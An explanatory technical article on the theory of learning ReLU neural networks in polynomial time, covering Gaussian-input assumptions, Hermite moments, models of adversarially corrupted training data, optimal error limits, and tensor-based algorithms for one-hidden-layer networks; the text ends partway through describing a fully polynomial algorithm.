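# Learning multi-layer ReLU neural networks in polynomial time, with clean and with adversarially corrupted training data

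## What it means to learn a ReLU network from examples

A ReLU network is a function that combines weighted sums with a simple non-linear step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. People train these widely used networks by adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Learning theory, the part of computer science that proves what algorithms can and cannot learn, studies an idealised version of this task. An unknown network labels inputs, and an algorithm must use these labelled examples to produce a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. Researchers have algorithms that provably do this in reasonable time for several classes of network, as long as every example is genuine. What can such an algorithm still guarantee when an adversary has corrupted part of the training data? Why are the known guarantees strong for a single ReLU but weak for networks with several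 layers?

### The network as a function

The ReLU is the function max(0, t): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden unit applies it to a weighted sum of the inputs, so a unit with weight vector w outputs ReLU(w·x) on the input x. Several units that read the same inputs form a hidden layer, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. Take two inputs and three hidden units with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and give them the output weights 1, 1 and −2:

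F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂)

On the input (3, 1), the three weighted sums are 4, −2 and 1. The ReLUs turn them into 4, 0 and 1, and the output is 4 + 0 − 2 = 2. On (1, 3), the sums are 4, 2 and 3, and the output is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. Working through the other cases gives F(x) = max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|). Each unit switches on or off along a line through the origin. The three lines cut the plane into six wedges, and F is linear inside each.

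A second hidden layer takes the values of the first as its inputs. If each layer's weights are written as a matrix, a network with two hidden layers is F(x) = W₂ φ(W₁ φ(W₀ x)), where φ applies the ReLU to every coordinate. Deeper networks repeat this nesting. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) uses this form. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, so a network with one hidden layer has depth one. Many papers count the output layer too and call the same network "depth two".

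Some networks add a constant, or bias, inside each ReLU. A network without biases is positively homogeneous, meaning F(tx) = t·F(x) for every t > 0. In the example, (9, 3) gives 6, three times the value at (3, 1). For a single unit, 2·ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(2w·x) are therefore the same function, so papers usually fix every weight vector at length one and use the output weights to set the scale.

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function can get. It is the smallest Λ for which |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ Λ‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs of inputs, and for F it is √2. Replacing x₂ by 1000·x₂ in every unit gives the network max(0, |x₁| − 1000|x₂|), whose Lipschitz constant is about 1000. This network still equals 1 at (1, 0), but it is zero except in two thin wedges around the x₁ axis, which contain about one direction in 1,600. A learner that has seen no example from the wedges cannot tell it from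 the zero function, so Chen and colleagues need a bound on the Lipschitz constant, even with one hidden layer. The network is zero outside the wedges because large positive and negative terms cancel there. This cannot happen in a positive sum of ReLUs, where all output weights are positive.

### What counts as success

The learner receives examples (x, y). Each input x is drawn independently from an input distribution, and in the clean case the label is y = f(x), where f is the unknown target network. The learner returns a function h, called its hypothesis. The error of h is the squared loss, the average of (h(x) − f(x))² over new inputs from the same distribution. The learner must achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ allows for an unlucky sample and is easy to reduce by repetition, so most of the theory concerns ε.

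An error of ε is hard to interpret without knowing how large the target's outputs are. Suppose x is standard Gaussian, meaning its coordinates are independent draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A single ReLU with a weight vector of length one then has an average squared output of 1/2, and a learner that ignores x and always answers 0.4 already has an error of about 0.34. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the error relative to the size of the target.

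Labels may also carry noise, or follow a pattern that no network in the class reproduces. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) separates these two sources of error. If g(x) is the average label at x, then the expected squared loss of a predictor h is exactly V plus the average of (g(x) − h(x))², where V is the variance of the labels around g, which no predictor can remove. OPT is the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves, and it is zero when the labels are clean. In agnostic learning, where the labels can be arbitrary, theorists compare the learner's loss with OPT.

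A proper learner must return a network of the target's form, while an improper learner may return any function it can evaluate. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is improper. It learns a positive sum of k ReLUs but returns a linear function plus a combination of up to k absolute values, which is a network with up to 2k ReLUs. Allowing improper learners can save time. For a single ReLU with bounded inputs and arbitrary labels, Goel, Klivans and colleagues showed in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) that an improper learner can run in time 2^O(1/ε), apart from factors polynomial in the dimension. They also showed that every proper learner needs an exponent of order 1/ε², if a plausible assumption about finding dense subgraphs holds. At ε = 0.1, those exponents are 10 and 100, up to constant factors.

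Predicting well is also a weaker requirement than recovering the weights. If two hidden units share the weight vector w, output weights of 1 and 3 give the same function as 2 and 2, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the two weight vectors are almost equal, the resulting functions are almost the same and hard to distinguish. Algorithms that recover weights therefore assume that the vectors are well separated or linearly independent, whereas a learner that only has to predict can treat a cluster of similar units as one.

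### Enough data, too many networks

The number of examples needed is not the obstacle to learning a ReLU network. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) measures the richness of a network class by its pseudodimension. This is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that networks in the class produce every pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds. For networks with W weights and biases in L layers, including the output layer, the pseudodimension is at most of order W·L·log W. Sample sizes can be derived from results of this kind, and *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022) gives about W/ε examples for a ReLU network to reach error ε, up to logarithmic factors. A network with 1000 inputs and 10 hidden units has 10,010 weights, so an error of 0.01 takes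 roughly a million examples.

With that much clean data, any network of the right size that fits all the examples will also predict well, but finding one is hard. The crudest method tries every weight vector on a fine grid. To come within distance 0.1 of every vector of length at most one in d dimensions, the standard construction uses up to 30^d grid points. For a single hidden unit, that is about 10^1477 points when d = 1000.

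A better search goes through divisions of the data instead of values of the weights. Each hidden unit in the first layer divides the examples by a hyperplane into those on which it is active and those on which it outputs zero. Hyperplanes can divide a data set D with d-dimensional inputs in only |D|^O(d) ways. Once the division for every unit is fixed, the network's output on each example is linear in the unknown weights (homogeneity lets the output weights be 1 or −1), so finding the best fit is a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) introduced this algorithm for one hidden layer. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) filled a gap in the argument for listing the divisions and extended the method to deeper networks in which each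 hidden unit feeds only one other. With one hidden layer of k units, the running time is |D|^O(kd), which is feasible for two inputs and a few units but not for a thousand inputs.

For worst-case data, no method is likely to do much better. Linear programming can fit a single ReLU to clean labels, because each positive label gives an equation w·x = y and each zero label gives an inequality w·x ≤ 0. But Goel and colleagues proved that for two or more units, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) notes that hardness of training carries over to proper learning when the input distribution can be arbitrary.

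### What "efficient" means

Papers in this field use "polynomial time" in different senses, and the corresponding running times differ greatly. Let d be the input dimension and k the number of hidden units. The table gives the number of steps for three running times at d = 1000.

| Running time | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| d²·k³ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| d²·2^k | 10⁹ | 10²¹ |
| d^k | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |

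At a billion steps per second, 10⁹ steps take a second, 10²¹ take more than 30,000 years, and 10³⁰ take far longer than the age of the universe. All three bounds are polynomial in d if k is fixed, but in the third the power of d grows with the network. The second is fixed-parameter tractable because the power of d is always 2 and the exponential growth is in a separate factor. Only the first can belong to a fully polynomial algorithm, whose running time is bounded by a single polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

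A fixed-parameter bound can still be enormous. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for networks without biases that uses d²·2^O(K³Λ²/ε²) examples, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant and K is the dimension of the hidden subspace, the span of the directions on which the output depends. With K = 2, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is already 800 before multiplying by the constant hidden in the O. The bound is valuable in theory because it shows that the dimension d is not the source of the difficulty, but it does not provide a practical algorithm at that accuracy.

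### Why the inputs are Gaussian

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, recall that under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm, proper or improper, can learn even networks with one hidden layer on every input distribution. Most of the theory therefore assumes standard Gaussian inputs, which *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) describes as perhaps the most natural choice. This distribution is the same in every direction, so for any w of length one, w·x is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and averages over a thousand dimensions reduce to averages over one or two.

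Other papers assume only that inputs and weights have bounded length. Some such bound is needed for a fixed error ε to make sense, since multiplying all inputs and labels by 100 multiplies every squared error by 10,000.

These theorems assume Gaussian inputs, so they concern a test case and not data such as photographs or text. Shamir (2016) gave evidence in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that a well-behaved input distribution, such as a Gaussian, is not enough on its own for gradient-based methods to succeed, and neither is a well-behaved target.

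### Hermite polynomials and statistical queries

Any function of a Gaussian variable z with a finite average square is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three, in normalised form, are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Under the Gaussian, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero and the square of each averages to one, so they act like perpendicular unit vectors. For the ReLU, the first three weights are 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, 1/2 and 1/√(4π) ≈ 0.28, and these terms account for about 98% of its average square. The weights at degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on are zero. If the target is a single ReLU with direction w, and θ is the angle between w and another direction u, then the average of y times the Hermite polynomial of degree p in u·x equals the ReLU's weight at degree p times (cos θ)^p. A learner can estimate this average, called a Hermite moment, from examples and use it to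 tell how close u is to the unknown w. For a sum of ReLUs, the moment is the sum of the individual units' moments.

Algorithms built on such moments use the data only through averages, and the statistical query (SQ) model makes this a requirement. Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys it. An SQ algorithm never sees individual examples. It submits a bounded function q of an example and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the true average of q. The query can be answered by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 for τ = 0.01. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits the SQ model because each step follows an average. Gaussian elimination solves equations taken from individual examples, so it falls outside the model. It can learn parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of bits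 contains an odd number of ones, while no efficient SQ algorithm can. A proof that SQ algorithms fail on a problem is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but a non-SQ algorithm may still solve it efficiently, as with parity.

Working with averages also gives some protection against corruption. If an adversary replaces a fraction η of the examples, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 moves by at most η, so a learner whose tolerance exceeds η still gets valid answers. Reyzin reports that, for targets with two possible values, any efficient SQ learner yields one that withstands a corrupted fraction of roughly ε. Hermite moments of a ReLU network lack this protection because the labels and polynomials are unbounded, so a single example with a huge label can shift the plain average by any amount.

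## The ways an adversary can corrupt training data

The damage one corrupted example does depends on which parts of it the adversary may change. Suppose we use least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, on 100 examples, with 50 at x = −1 labeled −1 and 50 at x = 1 labeled 1. Least squares finds the line y = x, which passes through every example. Now suppose an adversary changes one of the examples at (1, 1).

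| The example becomes | Fitted line | Prediction at x = −1 | Prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | y = x | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 101), label moved | y = 2x + 1 | −1 | 3 |
| (101, 1), input moved | y = 0.02x − 0.02 | −0.04 | 0 |
| (101, −101), both moved | y = −0.98x − 0.04 | 0.94 | −1.02 |

Raising one label by 100 raises the average label at x = 1 by 100/50 = 2, and the prediction there rises by the same amount. Raising it by 1,000 would raise the prediction by 20. Moving the input far from the others flattens the line, because such a distant example has a large effect on the slope and the line has to pass close to it. An adversary who controls both the input and the label can reverse the slope by corrupting one example in a hundred.

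Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors protects the fit against the moved label, but not against moved inputs. At x = 1, 49 of the 50 labels still agree, so the fit stays at y = x. With the example (101, −101) in the data, however, the total absolute error is 202 for y = x and 198 for y = −x, so y = −x becomes the better fit. Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos (2022), in *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise*, describe the same weakness when a few corrupted examples lie very far from the rest. Polynomials are even more sensitive to distant inputs because they grow faster than lines. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, point out that a single distant input can make the error of even a good polynomial arbitrarily large.

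### Six models of corruption

Learning theorists define an adversary by what it sees before it acts and what it may change. In the table, η is the corruption rate.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent zero-mean noise | There is no adversary | Every label gets a random error that averages zero and does not depend on the input |
| Massart noise | All examples, and which ones it controls | The labels of a random fraction η, below 1/2 |
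| Adversarial label noise | All examples | The labels of any fraction η it chooses |
| Malicious noise | The examples so far | Inputs and labels of a random fraction η |
| Bounded contamination | The whole clean sample | Inputs and labels of any fraction η it chooses |
| Heavy contamination | The whole clean sample | It adds examples of its own, possibly more than the clean ones, but removes none |

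**Independent zero-mean noise** gives labels y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ averages zero at every input. The noise doesn't change the average of y times any function of x, so a learner that relies on Hermite moments needs more examples but still estimates the right values. For labels of ±1, the counterpart is random flipping, which Angluin and Laird (1988) studied in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Each label changes sign with the same probability η < 1/2. This multiplies the average of y times a function of x by 1 − 2η, and a learner that knows η can divide by that factor to correct it. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can be adapted in this way to reach any accuracy, as long as η is bounded away from 1/2.

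Under **Massart noise**, each label equals f(x) with probability 1 − η, where η < 1/2, and otherwise an adversary may set it to any value, including the correct one. The learner does not know which labels the adversary changed. But chance decides which labels the adversary controls, so at every input the correct label has a probability above one half. If the same input came up many times, the median of its labels would be correct. Building on this idea, Diakonikolas and colleagues recover the weight vector of a single ReLU exactly and in polynomial time, under mild conditions on how the inputs are spread out.

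Under **adversarial label noise**, the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, up to a fraction η. With η = 0.01 it can corrupt every label in a region that contains 1% of the inputs, and a vote among neighbouring examples will not help there. In some papers the adversary looks at the sample before changing labels, while in others it commits in advance to a labelling rule that differs from the target with probability at most η. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that a learner for either version can be turned into a learner for the other, with a polynomial increase in the number of examples. When labels are real numbers, papers on agnostic learning usually measure the corruption by OPT instead of η.

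Under **malicious noise**, the adversary can corrupt inputs as well as labels. Independently for each example, with probability η, the adversary may replace it with any pair (x′, y′). The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. It cannot choose which clean examples are replaced, so in effect it can only add examples. In a simpler version due to Huber, the corrupted examples are drawn independently from one distribution that the adversary chooses. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that these two models are equivalent to each other and to "data poisoning", in which the adversary inspects the clean sample and then adds points.

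Under **bounded contamination**, the adversary can also remove clean examples. It sees the clean sample and replaces up to a fraction η of the examples with anything it chooses. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the model with a binomially distributed number of replaced examples. Recent papers fix a maximum instead, which makes little difference. In robust statistics, the same model is called strong contamination.

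Blanc and colleagues found that how much an adversary gains from being able to remove examples depends on whether the input distribution is fixed. If a learner must work for every distribution, an efficient algorithm for malicious noise yields an efficient one for bounded contamination, with error about η higher. If the distribution is fixed, as in most of the theory of ReLU networks, the gap between the noise rates that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor r there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under bounded contamination at rate η/r.

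Their construction hides a secret key in the labels, using a code with very few 1s. An adversary that can only add examples leaves contradictory copies, which reveal which bits are suspect, whereas one that can replace examples can change every 1 to a 0 without leaving contradictory copies. The class is artificial, and the gap between the two adversaries nearly disappears for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates bounded contamination at any rate below η/2. When labels are ±1, these algorithms include learners that use only averages of the label times a function of the input, because two contradictory examples cancel in every such average.

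In **heavy contamination**, a setting Klivans and colleagues defined for classifiers, the adversary adds examples to m clean ones, making a sample of up to Q·m. With Q = 3, two thirds of the data may be fake. The learner's error on clean data must be at most Q·opt + ε, where opt is the smallest fraction of mistakes that any classifier in the class makes on the whole contaminated sample. If the adversary adds a copy of every clean example with the opposite label, then Q = 2 and every classifier is wrong on half the sample, so the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when some classifier in the class fits nearly all the examples, including the fake ones.

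Added examples can harm learning even when all their labels are correct. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), an adversary sees the clean inputs, then adds inputs of its choice with correct labels. One algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can then have an expected error of 1/4, even when half the examples are clean. A learner that picks any classifier in the class that fits all the examples keeps its usual guarantee, since the added examples never contradict the target classifier.

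Only some of these models can be ranked by difficulty. At the same rate η, bounded contamination is at least as hard as Massart noise, adversarial label noise and malicious noise. Adversarial label noise and malicious noise are not directly comparable, because adversarial label noise lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt but change only their labels, while malicious noise lets it change the inputs but selects the examples at random. Zero-mean noise does not fit the ranking because it can change every label slightly, which no budget of η < 1 would allow. Heavy contamination permits far more fake data than the other models but no deletions.

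### Adversarial examples are a different problem

In all six models, the adversary corrupts the training data, and the test inputs are fresh draws from the clean distribution. The term "adversarial example" usually refers to the reverse situation, where the training data is clean and an attacker looks for a small shift δ to an ordinary test input x that makes h(x + δ) very different from h(x).

A learner can withstand corrupted training data but be vulnerable to small shifts of its input, or the reverse. The steep network max(0, |x₁| − 1000|x₂|) from the previous section drops from 1 at (1, 0) to 0 at (1, 0.001), so even a learner that has recovered it perfectly from clean data is vulnerable to tiny input shifts. By contrast, shifting the input of the line y = −0.98x − 0.04 from the least-squares example by 0.001 changes its output by less than 0.001, but its predictions at both x = −1 and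 x = 1 have the wrong sign.

Targeted poisoning lies between the two. The adversary knows which test input the learner will face and corrupts the training data to cause a mistake on that input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that if the learner may use randomness, the unavoidable extra error is of order √(Dη), up to logarithmic factors. D is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With D = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(Dη) is about 0.03, or roughly 300 times η. The adversary can do much less harm if it must corrupt the data before the test input is drawn.

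### The best possible error with binary labels

With ±1 labels, a classifier's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh clean input. Bshouty and colleagues proved that under bounded contamination no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class. The result applies to deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input.

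Suppose two functions in the class differ at only one input x*, which occurs with probability 2η. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, about 20 are copies of x*. The adversary flips the labels of 10 of them, which uses up its budget of 1%. The labels at x* are now evenly split whichever function is the target, so the data can't be used to tell which one it is. A deterministic classifier assigns one label to x*, and that label is wrong for one of the two possible targets, giving an error of at least 2η. The adversary changed only labels, so this limit also holds for adversarial label noise.

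A learner with unlimited time can match this limit by choosing the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. The target makes at most ηn mistakes on the n corrupted-sample examples, so the chosen classifier also makes at most ηn. In the worst case, it makes all ηn mistakes on examples the adversary left unchanged and also misclassifies the ηn clean examples the adversary removed, for a total of 2ηn mistakes on the original clean sample.

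A randomized classifier can do better by tossing a coin at x*. It is wrong there half the time, so its error is η for either target. No classifier can improve on this for both targets, because its errors against the two must add up to 2η. Whether a learner can always reach η stayed open for more than two decades, until *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled it for all three adversarial models. The table lists the best possible errors, with their values at η = 0.1 in brackets. It leaves out an extra ε, which more data makes as small as desired.

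| Model | Deterministic classifier | Randomized classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) (0.11) | half of that (0.06) |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η (0.20) | η (0.10) |
| Bounded contamination, known input distribution | 2η (0.20) | η (0.10) |
| Bounded contamination, unknown input distribution | 2η (0.20) | 3η/2 (0.15) |

The limits for malicious noise are lower because that adversary cannot choose which clean examples to remove. To balance the labels at x*, it must add at least as many copies of x* as there are clean ones. If x* has probability p, the clean copies make up (1 − η)p of the data, so a budget of η is enough only when p is at most η/(1 − η). Knowing the input distribution helps under bounded contamination because the learner can notice when some inputs have become too common or too rare.

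The 2η limit depends on an input that appears many times, and Gaussian inputs practically never repeat. Blanc shows that without such inputs, a randomized classifier can be turned into a deterministic one with about the same error by tossing the coin for each input once, in advance, and keeping the result. The tosses that cause errors and those that avoid them average out over many different inputs. Under Gaussian inputs, the limit is therefore η for both randomized and deterministic classifiers.

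These results describe what is possible with enough data. For bounded contamination with a known input distribution, Blanc's proof gives no efficient algorithm, though Klivans and colleagues have since found one for classes such as halfspaces under Gaussian inputs.

### Why real-valued labels are harder to protect

The limits above apply to a classifier's error against the clean target. In agnostic learning, the loss and OPT are both measured against the corrupted labels. With binary labels, a bound under one standard gives a bound under the other. If the adversary flips 1% of the labels, the target disagrees with the corrupted labels 1% of the time, so OPT is at most 0.01. A classifier with loss OPT + ε then disagrees with the target at most 2% + ε of the time. Conversely, Klivans and colleagues note that a learner with error 2η + ε against the clean target has a loss of at most 3·OPT +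 ε on the corrupted labels.

This connection fails with squared loss and real-valued labels. If the adversary shifts 1% of the labels by 100, the target's loss rises from 0 to 0.01 × 100² = 100, even though 99% of the data is clean. OPT rises by nearly as much, because a ReLU of ordinary size, with an average squared output of about 1/2, cannot fit a jump to 100 on 1% of the inputs. A model can therefore have a loss of OPT + ε even if its predictions are unrelated to the target.

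The adversary can make a wrong function have lower loss than the target. Suppose the target is ReLU(w·x) with Gaussian inputs, and the adversary changes the labels from 0 to 100 on the 1% of inputs where w·x is lowest. The target then has a squared loss of 100, while the reversed ReLU, ReLU(−w·x), has a loss of about 95.7 because it is positive on the corrupted inputs. A learner that has to achieve OPT + ε with ε = 1 therefore cannot output the true target. Measured against that target, the reversed ReLU has an error of 1, twice the error of always answering zero.

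If the learner knows the scale of the clean labels, it can limit this damage by clipping. In the example, the target exceeds 5 on fewer than one input in a million, so clipping every label to the range from 0 to 5 barely affects the clean data. The corrupted 1% then add at most 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 to the target's loss, which is far below 100 but still half of the target's average squared output. Clipping labels also doesn't protect against corrupted inputs. In the least-squares example, the point (101, 1) flattened the line even though its label was ordinary.

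## Learning networks with one hidden layer from clean data

A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes F(x) = Σ βᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), with k weight vectors wᵢ of length one and output weights βᵢ. The main difficulty is finding the directions wᵢ, because a learner that knows them can find the output weights by ordinary regression. With clean labels and Gaussian inputs, the learner can recover the directions from Hermite moments. Two papers from October 2026 showed how to do this in fully polynomial time when all output weights are positive. When the output weights have both signs, the moments of different units can cancel, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in k.

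### How the labels encode the weight vectors

Start with one unit w and a test direction u of length one, at an angle θ to w. For a Gaussian input, w·x equals cos θ·s + sin θ·z, where s = u·x and z is a standard Gaussian independent of s. Now average the degree-2 Hermite polynomial of w·x over z while keeping s fixed:

average of ((w·x)² − 1)/√2 = (cos²θ·s² + sin²θ − 1)/√2 = cos²θ·(s² − 1)/√2

The result is the same polynomial in u·x, multiplied by cos²θ. At degree q the factor is (cos θ)^q. Only the ReLU's own degree-q term, with weight c_q, contributes to its degree-q Hermite moment, which is therefore c_q·(cos θ)^q. Write h_q for the Hermite polynomial of degree q. Since cos θ = w·u, adding up the units of a network gives for every even degree 2p

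E[y·h₂ₚ(u·x)] / c₂ₚ = Σ βᵢ (wᵢ·u)²ᵖ

A learner can estimate the left side from examples for any u it chooses. Dividing by c₂ₚ magnifies the sampling error, but not by much. By Zheng's formula, |c₂ₚ| is 0.28 at degree 2, 0.08 at degree 4 and still 0.009 at degree 20.

Knowing the right side for every u is the same as knowing the tensor Σ βᵢ wᵢ^⊗2p. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and w^⊗2p has as its entries all the products of 2p coordinates of w. For 2p = 2, it is the matrix wwᵀ.

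The degree-2 moments alone do not identify the directions of the weight vectors. For example, if two units have output weight 1 and weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then Σ (wᵢ·u)² = u₁² + u₂², which is 1 for every u of length one. Two units with output weight 1 and weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give the same values. The degree-2 moments determine the plane that contains the weight vectors but not where they lie in it. The degree-4 moments distinguish the two networks, since at u = (1, 0) the sum Σ (wᵢ·u)⁴ is 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

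Splitting a large tensor into its terms is hard in general, so it helps to reduce it to a matrix first. Take the tensor of degree 2p + 2, multiply it by the coordinates of a probe vector u along 2p of its indices, and sum over those indices. This operation is a contraction, and it leaves the matrix

M(u) = Σ βᵢ (wᵢ·u)²ᵖ wᵢwᵢᵀ

Each unit's contribution to M(u) is now proportional to a high power of its correlation wᵢ·u with the probe u. Suppose two units with equal output weights have correlations 0.6 and 0.3. Their tenth powers are about 0.006 and 0.000006, a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1024. M(u) is then almost a multiple of w₁w₁ᵀ, and its top eigenvector lies within 0.03° of w₁, whatever the angle between the two weight vectors. If the first correlation were only 10% larger than the second, the same ratio would require about the 73rd power.

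When two units have weight vectors that point in almost the same direction, both remain after the amplification, and the top eigenvector lies close to both. The method therefore does not need to assume that weight vectors are well separated.

### What early tensor methods assumed

Earlier algorithms split the tensor into all its terms at once. For a network without biases, the degree-4 tensor is proportional to Σ βᵢ wᵢ^⊗4. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, Jennrich's algorithm finds these terms in polynomial time, even when the tensor contains small errors.

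Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015) proposed a general method for learning networks by tensor decomposition. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) points out that this method does not cover ReLUs, because its analysis needs smoothness and symmetry conditions that the ReLU does not meet. Ge, Lee and Ma (2018) handled positive sums of ReLUs without biases when the weight vectors are linearly independent.

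Awasthi and colleagues also allowed biases. A bias b multiplies a unit's term in the degree-q tensor by a factor that involves the Hermite polynomial of degree q − 2 evaluated at b. In the degree-4 tensor, this polynomial is proportional to b² − 1, so a unit with a bias of 1 or −1 disappears. Consecutive Hermite polynomials have no roots in common, so their algorithm decomposes several tensors and finds each unit in at least one of them.

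Very large biases cause a different problem. A unit ReLU(w·x + 5) is linear except on about 3 inputs in 10 million. No algorithm can separate two such units using a realistic sample, because their sum looks like a single linear function. The algorithm fits one linear function to everything the tensors miss, and its output has at most two more hidden units than the target.

All these algorithms recover the weights themselves, and their running times depend on how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. In the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. For two vectors of length one that are 1° apart, s is about 0.012, and at 0.01° it is about 0.00012. The bound keeps growing as the two vectors merge, although prediction gets no harder. Requiring linear independence also rules out networks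 with more hidden units than inputs. Awasthi and colleagues can relax this requirement if the weights have been randomly perturbed by a small amount.

### Faster algorithms for positive output weights

If the output weights are positive, a learner that only has to predict does not need these conditions, because the terms in M(u) cannot cancel each other. The learner can also estimate the network's scale from the average label, which is Σ βᵢ/√(2π). If this average is small, the whole network is small. This does not hold for weights of both signs, since the outputs can then be large and still average zero.

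Diakonikolas and colleagues summarise three earlier algorithms that came close to a fully polynomial bound. Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis (2020) used the degree-2 matrix to find a low-dimensional subspace, then searched through candidate networks inside it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) used higher moments to find polynomials that nearly vanish at all the weight vectors, which leaves a much smaller set of candidates. Diakonikolas and Kane (2025) estimated high-degree moments without writing out the tensors and used them to approximate the target by a polynomial.

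| Algorithm | Running time for a positive sum of k ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis (2020) | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2025) | poly(d, k)·2^poly(1/ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) and Zheng (2026) | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

For k = 50, k² is 2,500 while log² k is about 32 in base 2, so the second algorithm was a large improvement on the first. The third is polynomial in k but exponential in 1/ε. The hypotheses of the second and third algorithms are also so large that computing a prediction for even one new input can take more than polynomial time.

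### The fully polynomial algorithm step by step

Diakonikolas and colleagues begin with two simplifications. To reach a squared error of order ε, when every output weight is at most 1, the learner can ignore units whose output weight is below ε₀ = √ε/(4k). With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.0025. The other simplification removes the difference between w and −w. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the target is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values:

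F(x) = g·x + ½ Σ βᵢ |wᵢ·x|, with g = ½ Σ βᵢ wᵢ

The vector g is the average of y·x, so the learner can estimate it directly and subtract the linear part. The remainder does not change if wᵢ is replaced by −wᵢ, so the learner needs to find each direction only up to sign.

**Coarse directions.** The algorithm draws random probes u and computes the top eigenvector of M(u) for each. A probe is useful for wᵢ if its correlation with wᵢ is larger, by some constant factor, than its correlation with every unit that points in a different direction. If the weight vectors were perpendicular, each would have a 1/k chance of having the largest correlation with a given probe. In general, the proof considers probes whose correlation with wᵢ is unusually large, of order √log(k/λ), where λ is the smallest output weight the step has to detect. Such probes occur with probability at least 1/poly(k/λ), and they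 are very probably useful for wᵢ. Polynomially many probes therefore give, for every unit the step has to detect, at least one eigenvector within about 8° of wᵢ or −wᵢ. The algorithm cannot yet tell the good eigenvectors from the useless ones, so it keeps them all in a list.

**Complex probes.** The learner has to estimate M(u) from examples, and this takes too many if the probe is a random unit vector in the k-dimensional span of the weight vectors, which is the most obvious choice. Such a probe has a typical correlation of 1/√k with each weight vector. For k = 100, the tenth power of this correlation is 10⁻¹⁰, and estimating an average to that accuracy takes about 10²⁰ examples. Because the power has to grow with the logarithm of k/λ, learning with these probes needs d²·k^O(log(k/λ)) examples, which is more than any polynomial. Longer probes raise the correlations, but they also magnify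 the sampling error.

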